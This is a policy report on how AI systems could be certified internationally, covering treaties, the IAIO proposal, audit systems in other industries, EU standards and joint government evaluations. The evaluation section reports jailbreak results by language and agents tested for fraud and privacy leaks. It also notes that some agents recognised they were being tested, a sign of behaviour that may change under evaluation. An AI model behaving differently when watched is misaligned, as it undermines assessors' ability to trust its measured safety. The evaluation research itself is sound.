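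Under a framework convention, governments first agree on aims, definitions and regular meetings, then add protocols that set detailed duties. Each country can join or decline each protocol. Governments protected the ozone layer this way. The Vienna Convention of 1985 mainly required research and cooperation, and the Montreal Protocol of 1987 set limits on particular chemicals.

An AI convention could define high-risk systems and require countries to report serious incidents. A protocol on medical imaging could then set a test method and requirements for assessors, and require members to accept each other's certificates. Country B could join that protocol and stay out of one on hiring. Members of the 1958 vehicle agreement similarly choose which regulations to apply.

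The test methods would need frequent changes, and waiting for every parliament to ratify each one would soon leave the protocol out of date. The Montreal Protocol offers a partial solution. Its parties can tighten limits on chemicals it already covers by a two-thirds vote, provided that majorities of both developing and developed countries agree, and the change binds all parties. An AI protocol could allow similar votes on test methods but require ratification to cover a new kind of product.

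It is hard to predict how long this would take. The Montreal Protocol came two years after its convention, but the WHO's 2003 tobacco convention had no protocol until 2012, and that protocol took effect only in 2018.

The Council of Europe's AI convention is the nearest existing base for coordinating certification. The Council counted only 21 signatories in June 2026, although *Network architecture for global AI policy* (Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues, 2025) says that the Council's 46 member states and 36 others signed it. The convention's parties could negotiate a protocol on certification, but a country that did not help draft the convention needs an invitation to join, which makes it an awkward foundation for a worldwide system.

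Just Security argues more generally that treaties are hard to sustain without credible ways to verify what developers claim about their models and safety measures. This is a serious problem for frontier models, because their developers hold most of the evidence. It is less serious for the X-ray software, because Country B can buy a copy, run it on its own images and check whether the certificate was right.

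### A specialised agency

A specialised agency has its own founding treaty, members and budget, and works with the UN by agreement. Its charter determines how it adopts standards and whether they are binding. At ICAO, for example, a council elected by member countries adopts aviation standards by a two-thirds vote, and a country that cannot follow one must notify the organisation. An AI agency with similar powers could adopt the imaging test, approve assessors and suspend those that did poor work.

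ICAO and the WHO are better models for certifying AI products by use than the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the basis for the best-known proposals. Kerry and colleagues report that UN Secretary-General António Guterres and OpenAI's Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever have called for a body like the IAEA to regulate the most advanced AI. IAEA inspectors check that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. They can measure and seal a scarce physical material, whereas anyone with a copy of a hiring tool can make another.

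Governments have been reluctant to support even a modest central body. Expert advisers to the Secretary-General proposed a UN office to coordinate AI standards, but governments left it out of the Global Digital Compact in 2024. They also declined to let the UN Secretariat manage a fund for AI skills and infrastructure. Governments would find it much harder to accept an agency that could overrule them on product rules.

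China is building a World AI Cooperation Organization outside the UN. Tanner and Kerry's group report that 29 countries signed the agreement to establish it in July 2026, none of them Western. China presents it as a platform for cooperation on innovation, and it has no announced role in certification. If it took one on, it could compete with a UN agency for members.

### One central body or a network

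A central body is easier to justify for certification than for most other parts of AI policy, because somebody has to decide whether a certifier still qualifies. Suppose a certifier passes faulty X-ray software, and one network of regulators suspends the certifier while two others continue to recognise it. The software's maker could still use the certificate in those two networks. A single agency could suspend the certifier everywhere. It could also send one team to evaluate each country's certifiers, and give a vote to countries that belong to neither the G7 nor the OECD.

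Kerry and colleagues, from a forum run by the Brookings Institution and the Centre for European Policy Studies, argue for the opposite, a "network of networks". Both institutions receive money from large AI companies, which may prefer looser arrangements, but the argument deserves an answer on its merits.

Supporters of smaller coalitions expect like-minded countries to act faster and agree on more than a universal body in which the United States and China have to find common ground. Within a year of ChatGPT's release, the G7 had agreed on its Hiroshima code, American companies had made safety commitments to the White House, and 28 countries had signed a declaration on AI safety at Bletchley Park in England. The OECD then built the reporting system for the Hiroshima code, and dozens more governments backed it. By comparison, the UN's vehicle experts spent about five years drafting the rules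 for driverless cars.

Kerry and colleagues also see overlap between networks as an advantage. If one network stalls, others can continue, and different approaches serve as experiments, so a single flawed bias test is less likely to be adopted everywhere. Participants in the forum's later discussion worried that harmonisation could reduce requirements to the weakest level all countries would accept, and wanted countries to remain free to set stricter rules.

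But the quick results that Kerry and colleagues cite are all voluntary commitments. None obliges a regulator to accept a foreign certificate, and such an obligation takes longer to negotiate in any forum. Overlap is also less attractive when companies have to pay for it. Organisations can publish similar principles at little cost to anyone else, but if two networks do not recognise each other's assessors, the ten-person hiring firm has to pay for two reviews.

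The internet, which Kerry and colleagues use as their model, is less decentralised than their argument suggests. Thousands of independent networks carry its traffic, but they use common protocols, and one organisation, ICANN, coordinates a single worldwide list of top-level domains such as .com. Without that list, the same address could lead to different websites in different countries.

The UN's role in AI certification could be similarly small. Groups of countries would develop and compare tests, while a single public register would list the assessors each country recognised, the products each assessor was recognised for, and any suspended certificates. The register could build on the ITU's laboratory database. It would not oblige countries to accept each other's certificates, but a regulator could see within minutes that another country had suspended a certifier.

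## Could an international body certify countries instead of AI systems?

An international body could audit how well each country regulates AI and certify those that meet a minimum standard, while national regulators continued to check individual companies and products. Aviation, shipping and anti-money-laundering regulation already work partly this way. For AI, the idea is still a proposal, published in 2023, and no government appears to have taken it up. It would put the most pressure on medium-sized countries that export AI products, and the least on the United States and China, whose companies build most of the leading models.

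### The International AI Organization

In *International Governance of Civilian AI*, Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) proposed jurisdictional certification, in which an International AI Organization (IAIO) would certify countries rather than companies or products. Two of the twelve authors worked at Microsoft, and large AI companies save money when many markets share one set of rules.

The IAIO would write minimum standards together with national regulators. Its auditors would check whether each country had put the standards into law, whether its regulator could enforce them and, probably, whether enforcement achieved the intended results. The IAIO would have no power to punish anyone. Instead, member countries would pass laws against importing AI products if an uncertified country was part of the supply chain. They could also refuse to export specialised chips and other AI inputs to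 uncertified countries.

In a stronger version, a country would have to adopt these trade restrictions to be certified. Governments usually dislike punishing a trading partner and hope that someone else will do it, but under this rule punishment would be automatic unless governments agreed to change the system. Trager and colleagues admit that this version would be harder to launch, and that if one very large market left, others might drop their restrictions too.

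The proposal covers only civilian AI and focuses mainly on frontier models. It suggests that countries license the development of models trained with more than 10²⁴ calculations, a tenth of the level at which the EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk. AI companies above a certain size and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips would also need licences. Trager and colleagues say that the same structure could cover other risks, such as bias, once countries agreed on standards for them.

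For the X-ray software from earlier sections, IAIO auditors would assess whether the medical regulator in Country A, where the maker is based, has the power and staff to evaluate such products. They would not examine the software itself. If Country A passed, its IAIO certificate would lift the ban on Country B importing the software, but would not oblige Country B to accept Country A's approval of it. Countries would still need a recognition agreement for that, although the audits could replace much of the slow work of evaluating each other's regulators.

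The IAIO would offer to monitor companies in countries that cannot afford a capable regulator, and those countries' own authorities would impose any penalties. In other countries, only national regulators would inspect companies, so foreign officials would see fewer trade secrets.

### When joining pays

A government that cares only about money would join if exclusion cost more than regulation. The figures in this example are invented.

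Suppose a medium-sized country exports AI products worth €2 billion a year. If its customers shut it out, it can sell some products elsewhere and move workers to other industries, so it loses only a fifth of the value of the blocked sales. Regulation would cost it €30 million a year to run a regulator, plus 2.5% of export sales for companies to comply. A small country would also spend €30 million a year and 2.5% of export sales, but it exports only €100 million.

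| | Medium-sized country | Small country | Small country with IAIO monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly AI exports | €2 billion | €100 million | €100 million |
| Cost of a regulator | €30 million | €30 million | €5 million |
| Companies' compliance costs | €50 million | €2.5 million | €2.5 million |
| Loss if every customer country shuts it out | €400 million | €20 million | €20 million |
| Share of exports that members must buy before joining pays | 20% | Joining never pays | 37.5% |

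The medium-sized country would ignore a club that bought 15% of its AI exports but would join one that bought 25%. Each new member makes exclusion more expensive for the countries still outside, so the choice of founders matters a great deal. The small country would stay out even if the whole world joined, unless it could share the cost of a regulator. The scheme therefore needs IAIO monitoring if small countries are to take part willingly.

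The sums leave out the benefits of regulation to a country's own citizens and the harm from losing access to foreign chips, both of which would make joining more attractive. They also leave out what a government thinks regulation would do to its AI industry. Suppose a large power exports €20 billion of AI products and IAIO members buy half of them. Exclusion would cost it €2 billion a year. If its government believed that the IAIO's rules would slow its AI industry and cost €5 billion, it would stay out.

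Trager and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Steven Hoffman and others, which found that most international treaties had failed to produce their intended effects, but that those on trade or finance had done better. This supports using trade as an incentive, though governments may sign enforceable trade treaties mainly when they already intend to comply.

### How aviation audits work

ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, audits how governments supervise airlines, airports and air traffic control. Its auditors work through a standard list of questions in eight areas, such as pilot licensing and accident investigation. According to ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach*, if a country can't provide enough evidence on a question, the auditors record a finding and the country's score falls. For example, a country that satisfied 420 of 600 relevant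 questions would score 70%. ICAO later checks whether the country has corrected the fault. It can check documents if the fault was a missing law or written procedure, but other corrections require a visit.

By January 2025, ICAO had carried out audit work in 187 countries, which it says oversee 99% of international air traffic. ICAO cannot ground an airline, but its member countries can. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) runs its own checks against ICAO standards and can bar all of a country's airlines from the United States if that country's oversight falls short. China and the EU have related policies.

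Some countries have improved. Nigeria's score rose from 70% to 91% after an ICAO mission in 2026 confirmed its corrections, Omobola reports in the Nigerian newspaper *Vanguard*. But the worldwide average was about 68% at the end of 2024 and 69% a year later, according to The Bangladesh Monitor's *Fewer air accidents in 2025, fatalities rise on catastrophic crashes*. The average country therefore still fails almost a third of the questions after 25 years of audits.

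It is harder to show that the audits prevent crashes. Trager and colleagues note that the world had 41 civil aviation accidents in 1944, when governments founded ICAO, and 23 in 2019, even though passenger numbers had grown many thousandfold. But ICAO started this audit programme only around 1999, and better engines, radar and pilot training must explain much of the improvement. Although the figures are good evidence that aviation became safer under international rules, they are weak evidence that auditing governments was the cause.

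### Shipping and money laundering

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, audits whether its members apply its rules. These audits have been compulsory since 2016. A country that falls short has to plan how to fix the problems, but the IMO cannot penalise it. Other countries can detain its ships or refuse them entry to port, and ships that have called at its ports may face inspections and delays. The IMO describes the possible economic consequences as "serious and far reaching".

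Several IMO treaties also require members to hold ships from non-member countries to the same rules, so a shipowner gains little by registering a ship in a country that never signed. Trager and colleagues cite maritime law as a case where compulsory enforcement has worked well, but they give no figures on whether the audits changed how countries behave.

Port inspectors can board a ship and check its lifeboats whether or not they trust the country that registered it. AI regulators would often lack this direct access. Country B could test a copy of the X-ray software, but it could not easily inspect a model that runs on a server abroad.

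The G7 set up the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989, without a treaty, to fight money laundering. It has 40 recommendations, such as requiring banks to know who their customers are. Experts from other countries evaluate each country's laws and use 11 outcomes to judge whether those laws work. FATF puts countries with serious weaknesses on a public "grey" list or, in the worst cases, a "black" list. Banks elsewhere then tend to treat business with those countries as riskier, which makes it slower and more expensive. FATF can also call on other governments to take stronger measures against blacklisted countries.

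According to Trager and colleagues, 76% of countries complied with the recommendations in 2022, up from 36% in 2012. This is the largest change in behaviour they report for any of the three systems. However, they acknowledge that nobody can easily tell whether money laundering has fallen, because criminals hide it.

*Beyond Training* (2026), a paper on supervising AI models in use, gives a reason to think the FATF system matters anyway. Someone turned away by one bank can try a bank abroad, an informal money dealer or cryptocurrency. The paper says money-laundering controls survive because of FATF, its evaluations and a network through which national financial investigators share information. AI users can switch suppliers even more easily, so a country that regulates alone may only send them to suppliers elsewhere. This is an argument by analogy, and the paper does not measure how much evasion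 FATF prevents.

### Other designs, and reactions since 2025

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) surveys four kinds of international body: a commission to build scientific agreement, an organisation to set and possibly monitor standards, a partnership to spread access to AI, and a joint project for safety research. The standards body, called the Advanced AI Governance Organization, closely resembles the IAIO. It could support regulators, audit countries and encourage members to restrict AI imports from uncertified countries. Robert Trager, Lewis Ho and Allison Carnegie co-wrote both papers, so the resemblance is not independent support for the IAIO.

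Ho and colleagues are more cautious about whether the body would work. They expect standards to lag behind the technology and see no easy way to decide which systems to include, since billions of people already use AI. They also warn that a small founding group might find it harder to recruit other countries later. They conclude that the body may be valuable if advanced AI poses global risks that countries cannot defend against on their own.

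By that test, the case for covering most high-risk products is weaker. A biased hiring tool mainly harms applicants in the country where employers use it, and that country can ban the tool. An international audit would still help a government that lacks the expertise to spot the bias, but the country wouldn't need it for protection from other countries' carelessness.

Later work has mostly mentioned the two proposals in passing or preferred direct inspection. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, rate trade and the sharing of AI's benefits as the most promising incentives for countries to sign an agreement, but their proposed treaty would have government AI safety institutes audit the most powerful models directly. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a body modelled on the IAEA, the nuclear inspectorate,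 to set standards for frontier AI and carry out inspections. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that the IAEA depends on countries' consent and cannot enforce its findings alone, and that an AI version would have the same limits. It also reports that Lennart Heim, another author of the IAIO proposal, and others have suggested that countries could coordinate oversight of computing power through peer review like FATF's.

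Scholefield and colleagues compare the IAIO's import ban to the EU AI Act, which also keeps non-compliant systems out of a large market. However, the EU judges the system itself, so a compliant system from a badly regulated country can enter, while IAIO members would reject it because of where it came from. Their comparison omits this difference, which matters to exporters.

Researchers with no official mandate have also begun to grade countries. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* sorts them into tiers. For AI agents, a country reaches the top tier only if it has rules on permissions, oversight and traceability and its regulators have taken action. The study also looks for joint investigations with other countries since 2024 and for rulings against foreign AI providers. An IAIO could start with similar criteria. But public records show only that a regulator acted, so official auditors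 would need to see the regulator's files to judge whether it was right to act.

### If a large power stays out

If the United States did not qualify, members of the IAIO would have to either shut out American models, on which many of their own companies rely, or ignore their own rule. The export restrictions would also have little effect, since Nvidia, an American company, dominates the supply of advanced AI chips.

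Trager and colleagues recognise that the most powerful countries have less in common on AI than on aviation or nuclear power. They suggest reserving board seats for countries with advanced AI industries, as the IAEA does for nuclear technology, and perhaps starting with a smaller group. Reserved seats would give the United States and China influence but would not reduce the cost of regulation to them. A smaller group would attract only countries that sell a lot to it. Scholefield and colleagues are right that the trade incentive could become powerful if countries like the United States and China adopted it, but the problem is getting those countries to adopt it.

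For high-risk products, the IAIO could avoid part of this difficulty by certifying countries one sector at a time. The United States might qualify for medical devices, which it already regulates strictly, without regulating hiring tools. ICAO scores its eight audit areas separately, and under the OECD's chemicals system, other countries have to accept a country's data only for the types of product its inspectors cover. The import rule would then have to depend on who regulates the finished product. If the rule also covered the underlying model, American X-ray software built on an unlicensed American model would still be illegal to import.

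### Good laws and weak enforcement

ICAO's results suggest a serious risk that a country could pass the right laws, earn its certificate and then do very little. In 2022–24 countries scored 57% on resolving known safety problems and 63% on continuing surveillance, both below the average for all questions. Accident investigation was the weakest of the eight areas, at 56%. Countries asked ICAO to postpone ten of its activities in those years. At the end of 2024, nine "significant safety concerns", ICAO's most serious kind of finding, were still open.

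These figures also show that auditors can detect weak enforcement if they look for it, which is why FATF grades outcomes separately. An IAIO auditor could pick 20 approvals of medical software at random, have independent experts repeat the assessments and count the disagreements. If the experts rejected five products that the regulator had approved, the country could not easily dismiss the result as a paperwork problem. This would be expensive, and it would work only where experts agree on how to test the product.

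### Trade law

Trager and colleagues argue that the import and export restrictions would fall under the WTO's exceptions for health and security, which do not excuse arbitrary discrimination. A WTO panel would weigh how important the goal is, how much the restrictions contribute to it and how much they limit trade. It would also ask whether a milder measure was reasonably available. Because the restrictions would follow an agreed international standard, Trager and colleagues expect them to pass this test if they are effective.

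The question about milder measures is harder than they suggest. Country B could test the X-ray software instead of banning everything from the country that made it. In 1998, the WTO's Appellate Body considered a similar scheme, in which the United States banned shrimp from countries it had not certified as protecting sea turtles. The judges accepted the goal but ruled that the United States had applied the ban unfairly, partly because it turned away shrimp from uncertified countries even if it was caught with turtle-safe nets. The United States then made its rules more flexible, and they survived a challenge in 2001.

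The IAIO's members could protect themselves in the same way, by letting a company from an uncertified country pay for a full assessment of its product in the importing country. But this would weaken the incentive to join. If direct assessment cost the medium-sized country's exporters 5% of their sales, exclusion would cost at most €100 million a year instead of €400 million. Joining would then save the country money only if members bought more than 80% of its AI exports, instead of 20%. The ban would be easier to defend for frontier models, because a government could argue that no test of the finished product reveals whether the developer guards against theft or misuse.

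### Pressure on poorer countries

A poor country may fail an audit for lack of trained staff rather than lack of will. In ICAO's audits, countries scored only 63% on having qualified technical personnel. If the IAIO then excluded such a country, its companies could lose customers and be unable to buy advanced chips. The country might also have had little say in setting the standards.

Outside training can help countries fix safety problems. After an ICAO audit of Kyrgyzstan in 2016, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States trained Kyrgyz officials on site, and the country resolved a serious safety concern. Trager and colleagues want the IAIO to offer similar help, share safe AI technology and give board seats to countries without frontier AI. A fair version would also delay sanctions while a country followed an agreed plan. It would exempt ordinary products that pose no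 danger to others, so a clinic in an uncertified country could still import X-ray software.

### Finding the AI inside a product

Trager and colleagues describe the import rule in more than one way. The broadest version covers any AI involved in developing a product. Under that version, a washing machine would be illegal if an engineer had asked a chatbot from an uncertified country for help with the circuit board. Few governments would want to enforce such a rule, and none could, because customs officers cannot see which AI a manufacturer used.

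Tracing an AI system to its country of origin has been compared to certifying timber, where auditors follow wood from the forest to the shop. Digital labels can record the origin of a file in a similar way. But a company can download a free model from an uncertified country, retrain it a little and present it as its own. Checking this would require access to the company's training records.

A narrower rule would cover only AI that operates in the product after sale and performs a high-risk function. The maker of the X-ray software would name the model it uses and the country where the developer trained it, and would face a penalty for lying. The regulator assessing the software already needs much of this information. The rule would exempt the washing machine and the great majority of imports.

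## Are there tests and assessors good enough to certify AI systems?

Tests and assessors are not yet good enough to certify AI systems for most high-risk uses. Assessors can check how a company manages its AI work, and they can measure how well a system performs narrow tasks that have a right answer, such as finding tumours. But by October 2026 the EU had only one of the technical standards that its AI Act relies on, and government laboratories that tested the same model in 2024 got different scores. The companies being assessed also usually choose and pay their assessors, an arrangement that has failed badly in other industries.

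### Europe's late standards

The AI Act describes its requirements in general terms. For example, it requires a high-risk system to reach "an appropriate level of accuracy" and leaves it to harmonised standards to explain how a company can show that its system does.

In May 2023, the European Commission asked the standards organisations CEN and CENELEC to deliver these standards by April 2025, but they missed the deadline. The Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) then set a new deadline of 31 August 2025, less than ten weeks away. It lists ten subjects for the standards: risk management, data, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment. CEN and CENELEC missed this deadline too, and probably never expected to meet it. Their AI committee's presentation three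 weeks later, the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), projected its first standards for the second half of 2026.

The committee blamed the novelty and complexity of the work, the time needed for consensus among people from more than 20 countries, and an influx of experts who had never drafted a standard. CEN and CENELEC also could not save time by simply adopting ISO or IEC standards, because the Commission lets them base a European standard on an international one only if it is compatible with the AI Act's definitions, its requirements and the EU's values. This condition protects the Act from weaker rules written elsewhere, but each departure from the international text makes it harder for other countries to treat European test results as equivalent to their own.

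In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC adopted emergency measures that let them publish a draft standard without the usual formal vote if it does well in public consultation. Comments from the consultation then go into the next version, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). An assessor may therefore have to apply a standard with known faults. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 11* (2025) adds that small groups of already active experts were to finish the texts.

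CEN and CENELEC adopted the first of the standards, EN 18286, on 12 July 2026. It gained legal effect on 14 October, when the Commission published its reference in the EU's Official Journal, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. EN 18286 covers a provider's quality-management system, including how it controls and documents development. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) overstates the case when it says "This standard changes everything," because the maker of the hiring tool can use EN 18286 to show that it runs its business properly, but not that its tool ranks applicants fairly.

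The European Parliament reported in October that the other requested standards were still in development. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a Luxembourg government data sheet, shows that by July the committee had published a standard on the competence of professional AI ethicists but had not finished those on bias, datasets, cybersecurity and conformity assessment. The German standards body DIN (2026) was collecting comments on the risk-management draft until 11 November, about a year before the first high-risk rules begin to apply.

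Even the finished standards may not specify what counts as a pass. The Commission asked for "objectively verifiable criteria" where applicable. But according to StandICT.eu's *prEN 18228 AI Risk Management (CEN/CENELEC JTC21)*, the draft risk-management standard requires each provider to set its own criteria for acceptable risk and does not specify acceptable levels. Suppose one maker of X-ray software accepts missing 5% of tumours and another accepts 12%. Both could comply with the standard if they justified their limits and met them. A foreign regulator that saw only the two certificates would not know that one product was allowed to miss more than twice as many tumours as the other.

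These are partly political choices, and outsiders cannot easily see who makes them. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, complained to the European Ombudsman that a few large companies dominated the work and that the experts' affiliations were secret. The European Commission replied that it had no documents showing those affiliations. The Commission can refuse to give a standard legal effect, and in February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts. But it says it cannot interfere in the technical content of a standard that follows the proper procedure and matches the law. It could therefore reject a standard that ignored bias altogether, but would have more difficulty rejecting one that measured bias in the way most convenient for the companies that drafted it, because the Act does not prescribe a measure.

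### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

Companies can already get a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for AI management systems published in December 2023. Like other management-system certificates, the certificate covers the company's procedures rather than its products.

An auditor of the hiring tool's maker might find that the firm requires staff to test each release for bias and a director to approve the results. The auditor would check that the director had signed the records of recent releases. But if the firm had set itself a lax limit on bias, the director could have approved a release that ranked women lower than equally qualified men. A good auditor might question the limit, but the certificate would not establish that the tool is fair.

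ISO/IEC 42001 also falls short of the AI Act's rules on management. BSI (2026), the British standards body, compared it with Article 17, which sets out what a provider's quality-management system must include. BSI found nothing in the standard about a strategy for conformity assessment, the reporting of serious incidents or communication with authorities. The standard also lets a company choose among its data-management controls, whereas the Act makes data procedures compulsory. BSI sells standards and certificates, so it gains if companies need both, but anyone can check the comparison against the texts. EN 18286 fills these gaps, though it too is a standard for managing a company.

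Even when general standards cover the product itself, they leave open how much error is acceptable in a particular use. *An Open Knowledge Graph-Based Approach for Mapping Concepts and Requirements* (Hernandez, Golpayegani and Lewis, 2024) gives the example of speech-recognition software that misunderstands some accents, which may be tolerable in a primary-school assessment but not when someone is calling an ambulance. A standard for all AI systems can tell the providers of both systems to test a range of accents, but someone who knows about ambulance calls still has to decide how many misheard addresses are too many.

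### A trial certification of an emotion detector

In *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026) tried to take a real system through an assessment. The system was the software behind RIOT, an art installation in which a film changes according to the visitor's emotions. The software uses webcam images to classify the visitor's face as showing anger, fear, calm or surprise.

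Autischer and colleagues used a catalogue of questions from Fraunhofer, a German research organisation, in place of the missing European standards. The catalogue covers fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability, safety and security, and data protection. The team assessed only reliability and fairness, for lack of time.

The original software was no longer maintained, so they rebuilt it, tested the copy and then developed a better version.

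| Measure | Rebuilt original | Improved version |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 53.9% | 68.2% |
| Average confidence in its answers | 27% | 78.7% |
| Accuracy for women and men | Not measured | 69.8% and 66.2% |
| Accuracy for white, Asian and African-American faces | Not measured | Nearly 70%, 67% and 62% |
| Accuracy for people aged 70 and over | Not measured | 45.6% |

The original documentation reported accuracy but not confidence, so an assessor who read only the paperwork would have missed a serious fault. With four categories, a system with no information would give each one a probability of 25%. The rebuilt original gave its chosen answer about 27%. Its entropy, a measure of how evenly a system spreads probability across the categories, was 1.38, and the maximum for four categories is 1.39. It was right about half the time, but its probabilities were so close together that a slight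 change in lighting might have led it to choose a different emotion.

Autischer and colleagues concluded that the improved version met the catalogue's requirements on both subjects. It is certainly better, but their conclusion is debatable. The two versions were tested on different images, so part of the gain in accuracy may come from the change of test. The improved version's average confidence is about ten points higher than its accuracy. If both figures come from the same images, it has gone from underconfident to overconfident, which another assessor might count as a fault. The racial categories came from separate software that guesses race from a photograph, so that software's mistakes affect the fairness results.

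The pass marks are just as debatable. Autischer and colleagues required 60% accuracy and accepted a gap of almost eight percentage points between racial groups, but the AI Act contains neither number. They also let the software pass even though it misread most people over 70, because elderly people were not the installation's main audience. They warned that the problem would have to be solved for other uses. A care home that relied on the same result would be buying software that misreads most of its residents.

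After passing, the system was still far from legal conformity. The Fraunhofer catalogue is not a harmonised standard, and completing it is not one of the Act's assessment procedures. The provider would still need a quality-management system, full technical documentation and a plan for monitoring the software in use. It also could not offer the system for use in workplaces or schools, where the EU has banned emotion recognition since February 2025 except for medical or safety reasons. Because emotion recognition is a biometric use, self-certification would not be enough until harmonised standards are available, and a notified body would have to assess the system.

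### Software that changes and models that belong to someone else

If regulators require a short test after every software update, they have to decide what to compare the result with. Suppose X-ray software finds 94% of tumours when it is certified, the minimum is 90%, and each monthly update is allowed to find up to half a percentage point fewer than the version before it. After nine updates the software could find only 89.5%, even though every update passed. Comparing each update with the certified version, or with the 90% minimum, would avoid this.

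Such tests are of little help if the hiring tool runs on another company's general-purpose model, which may change without the firm's knowledge. The tool might start ranking parents lower, for example, because the developer changed how the model treats career gaps. The firm could require a fixed version in its contract, and a certificate could name that version, but both would last only as long as the developer kept that version running.

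There is no European standard for general-purpose models either, and the European Parliament notes that the Commission had not even requested one by October 2026. The Commission points developers to a voluntary code of practice, but developers who follow it are not legally presumed to comply. An assessor of the hiring tool may therefore receive a description of the model from its developer but have no agreed way to check that description.

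### Three joint tests by government institutes

The best evidence on whether laboratories in different countries would reach the same result comes from joint tests by the international network of government AI institutes. The British institute lists ten members (UK AISI, 2026): Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. They tested general-purpose language models rather than hiring or medical products, but the difficulties they met would also affect tests of those products.

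In the 2024 pilot, three institutes gave the same model the same school mathematics problems and, in a separate test, questions about short texts, including some questions that had no answer. Singapore AISI published the scores.

| Institute | Mathematics | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9%, corrected to 96.2% | 77.5 |
| Britain | 94.8% | 73.3 |
| United States | 96.4% | 82.7 |

The mathematics scores at first differed by more than five percentage points. The teams exchanged code, read each other's transcripts, and found that they had set different limits on answer length and extracted the final number in different ways. After they corrected these differences, the gap was 1.6 points. This result is encouraging, but the teams needed full access to each other's work, so a regulator that received only a foreign certificate could not have found the cause.

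The reading scores differed because the American team told the model to reason step by step and spent longer refining its instructions, while the other two teams kept theirs basic. If the pass mark had been 80, the model would have passed in the United States and failed in Britain and Singapore, even though no team had made a mistake. The American team measured how well the model can do with expert help, while the others measured how well it does with ordinary instructions. A certification test would have to specify which of these matters. For a hiring tool, it would be sensible to test with the instructions that the maker actually uses.

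The next exercise tested whether two models refused harmful requests in ten languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that human reviewers judged an average of 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. Results in other languages were mostly a little worse than in English, and within about 10 to 15 points of it. The gap was sometimes much wider for "jailbreaks", which are attempts to trick a model into ignoring its rules. At least one of the models gave acceptable answers to only about half of these in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili. On privacy, however, both models did worse in English than in some of the other languages.

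A test needs more than translation to work in another country. The Canadian team translated prompts into Hong Kong Cantonese but judged the answers from the standpoint of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. Some requests that were meant to be malicious were not malicious under Canadian law. A test of whether hiring software unlawfully considered an applicant's age or criminal record would have the same problem, because countries have different rules on both.

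The exercise also examined a popular way to save money, letting another AI model mark the answers. The AI marker disagreed with people in 18.9% of cases in Japanese and 15% in Telugu. Out of 400 Japanese answers from one of the models, people judged 81 unacceptable, and the AI marker passed 40 of those. It rated about 90% of the answers acceptable, compared with 80% for people. With a pass mark of 85%, the model would have passed when marked by AI and failed when marked by people. The AI marker's most common mistake was to accept an answer that opened with a warning and then gave the harmful information anyway.

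Human marking also has problems. The Japanese team said its reviewers could see which model had written an answer and the AI marker's decision, which may have influenced them. Korean reviewers sometimes changed their minds when they saw the same answer again.

In the third exercise, the institutes tested whether AI agents with software tools such as email would commit fraud or leak private information. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that one model behaved safely in 46% of tasks on average and the other in 23%. The two AI markers disagreed with people more often than in the previous exercise, in 15% to 41% of cases depending on the language and the marker. People also disagreed with each other, for instance about whether an agent may send a patient's data to a doctor without removing the name.

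Each model was tested on only 156 tasks per language. For a model that passes 46% of them, the margin of error from the choice of tasks alone is about plus or minus eight percentage points. If a certificate required 50%, whether that model earned it would depend heavily on luck. More tasks would reduce the error, but people have to read what the agent did in each one, and quadrupling the number of tasks would only halve the margin.

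A few agents noticed that the test was a simulation. One produced a false identity as instructed and added that people should use such simulations responsibly. If a system behaves differently when it recognises a test, its score is a poor predictor of how it will behave with customers, so assessors also need evidence from real use.

The last two exercises provide little evidence about whether laboratories would agree, because Singapore ran most of the tests and the other institutes mainly translated the material and judged the answers. Only the pilot directly compared several institutes' scores on the same test, and its tests were probably too easy. The network, now called NAAIMES, has since turned its experience into guidance, which includes sections on running and debugging an evaluation and keeping track of the results (NAAIMES, 2026). NIST describes the consensus from a December 2025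 network meeting as preliminary. Common procedures would prevent mistakes like those in the mathematics test, but regulators would still have to agree on what to measure and where to set the pass mark.

### Accreditation and the supply of assessors

The two international networks of accreditation bodies, IAF (mainly for certifiers) and ILAC (for laboratories and inspectors), merged at the start of 2026 into Global Accreditation Cooperation. Its members agree to treat each other's accreditations as equivalent, but the agreement does not oblige regulators to accept a foreign laboratory's results.

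An accreditor also needs criteria for assessing certifiers, and those specific to AI mainly cover auditors of management systems. Portail Qualité's list includes ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, which sets requirements for organisations that certify companies under ISO/IEC 42001. The closest equivalents for products, a European framework for AI conformity assessment and an international guide to designing assessment schemes, were both unfinished in July 2026. An accreditor can assess a product certifier under the general rules for such bodies, but there is no agreed list of what the certifier's staff should know about neural networks, and no agreed way for them to show that they can test for bias.

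It is unclear how many notified bodies EU member states have designated under the AI Act. Experience with medical devices suggests the number will grow slowly. The EU adopted a stricter medical devices law in 2017. When it took effect in May 2021, member states had designated only about 20 notified bodies under it. Manufacturers could not get appointments, and in 2023 the EU gave many older devices until 2027 or 2028 to obtain new certificates.

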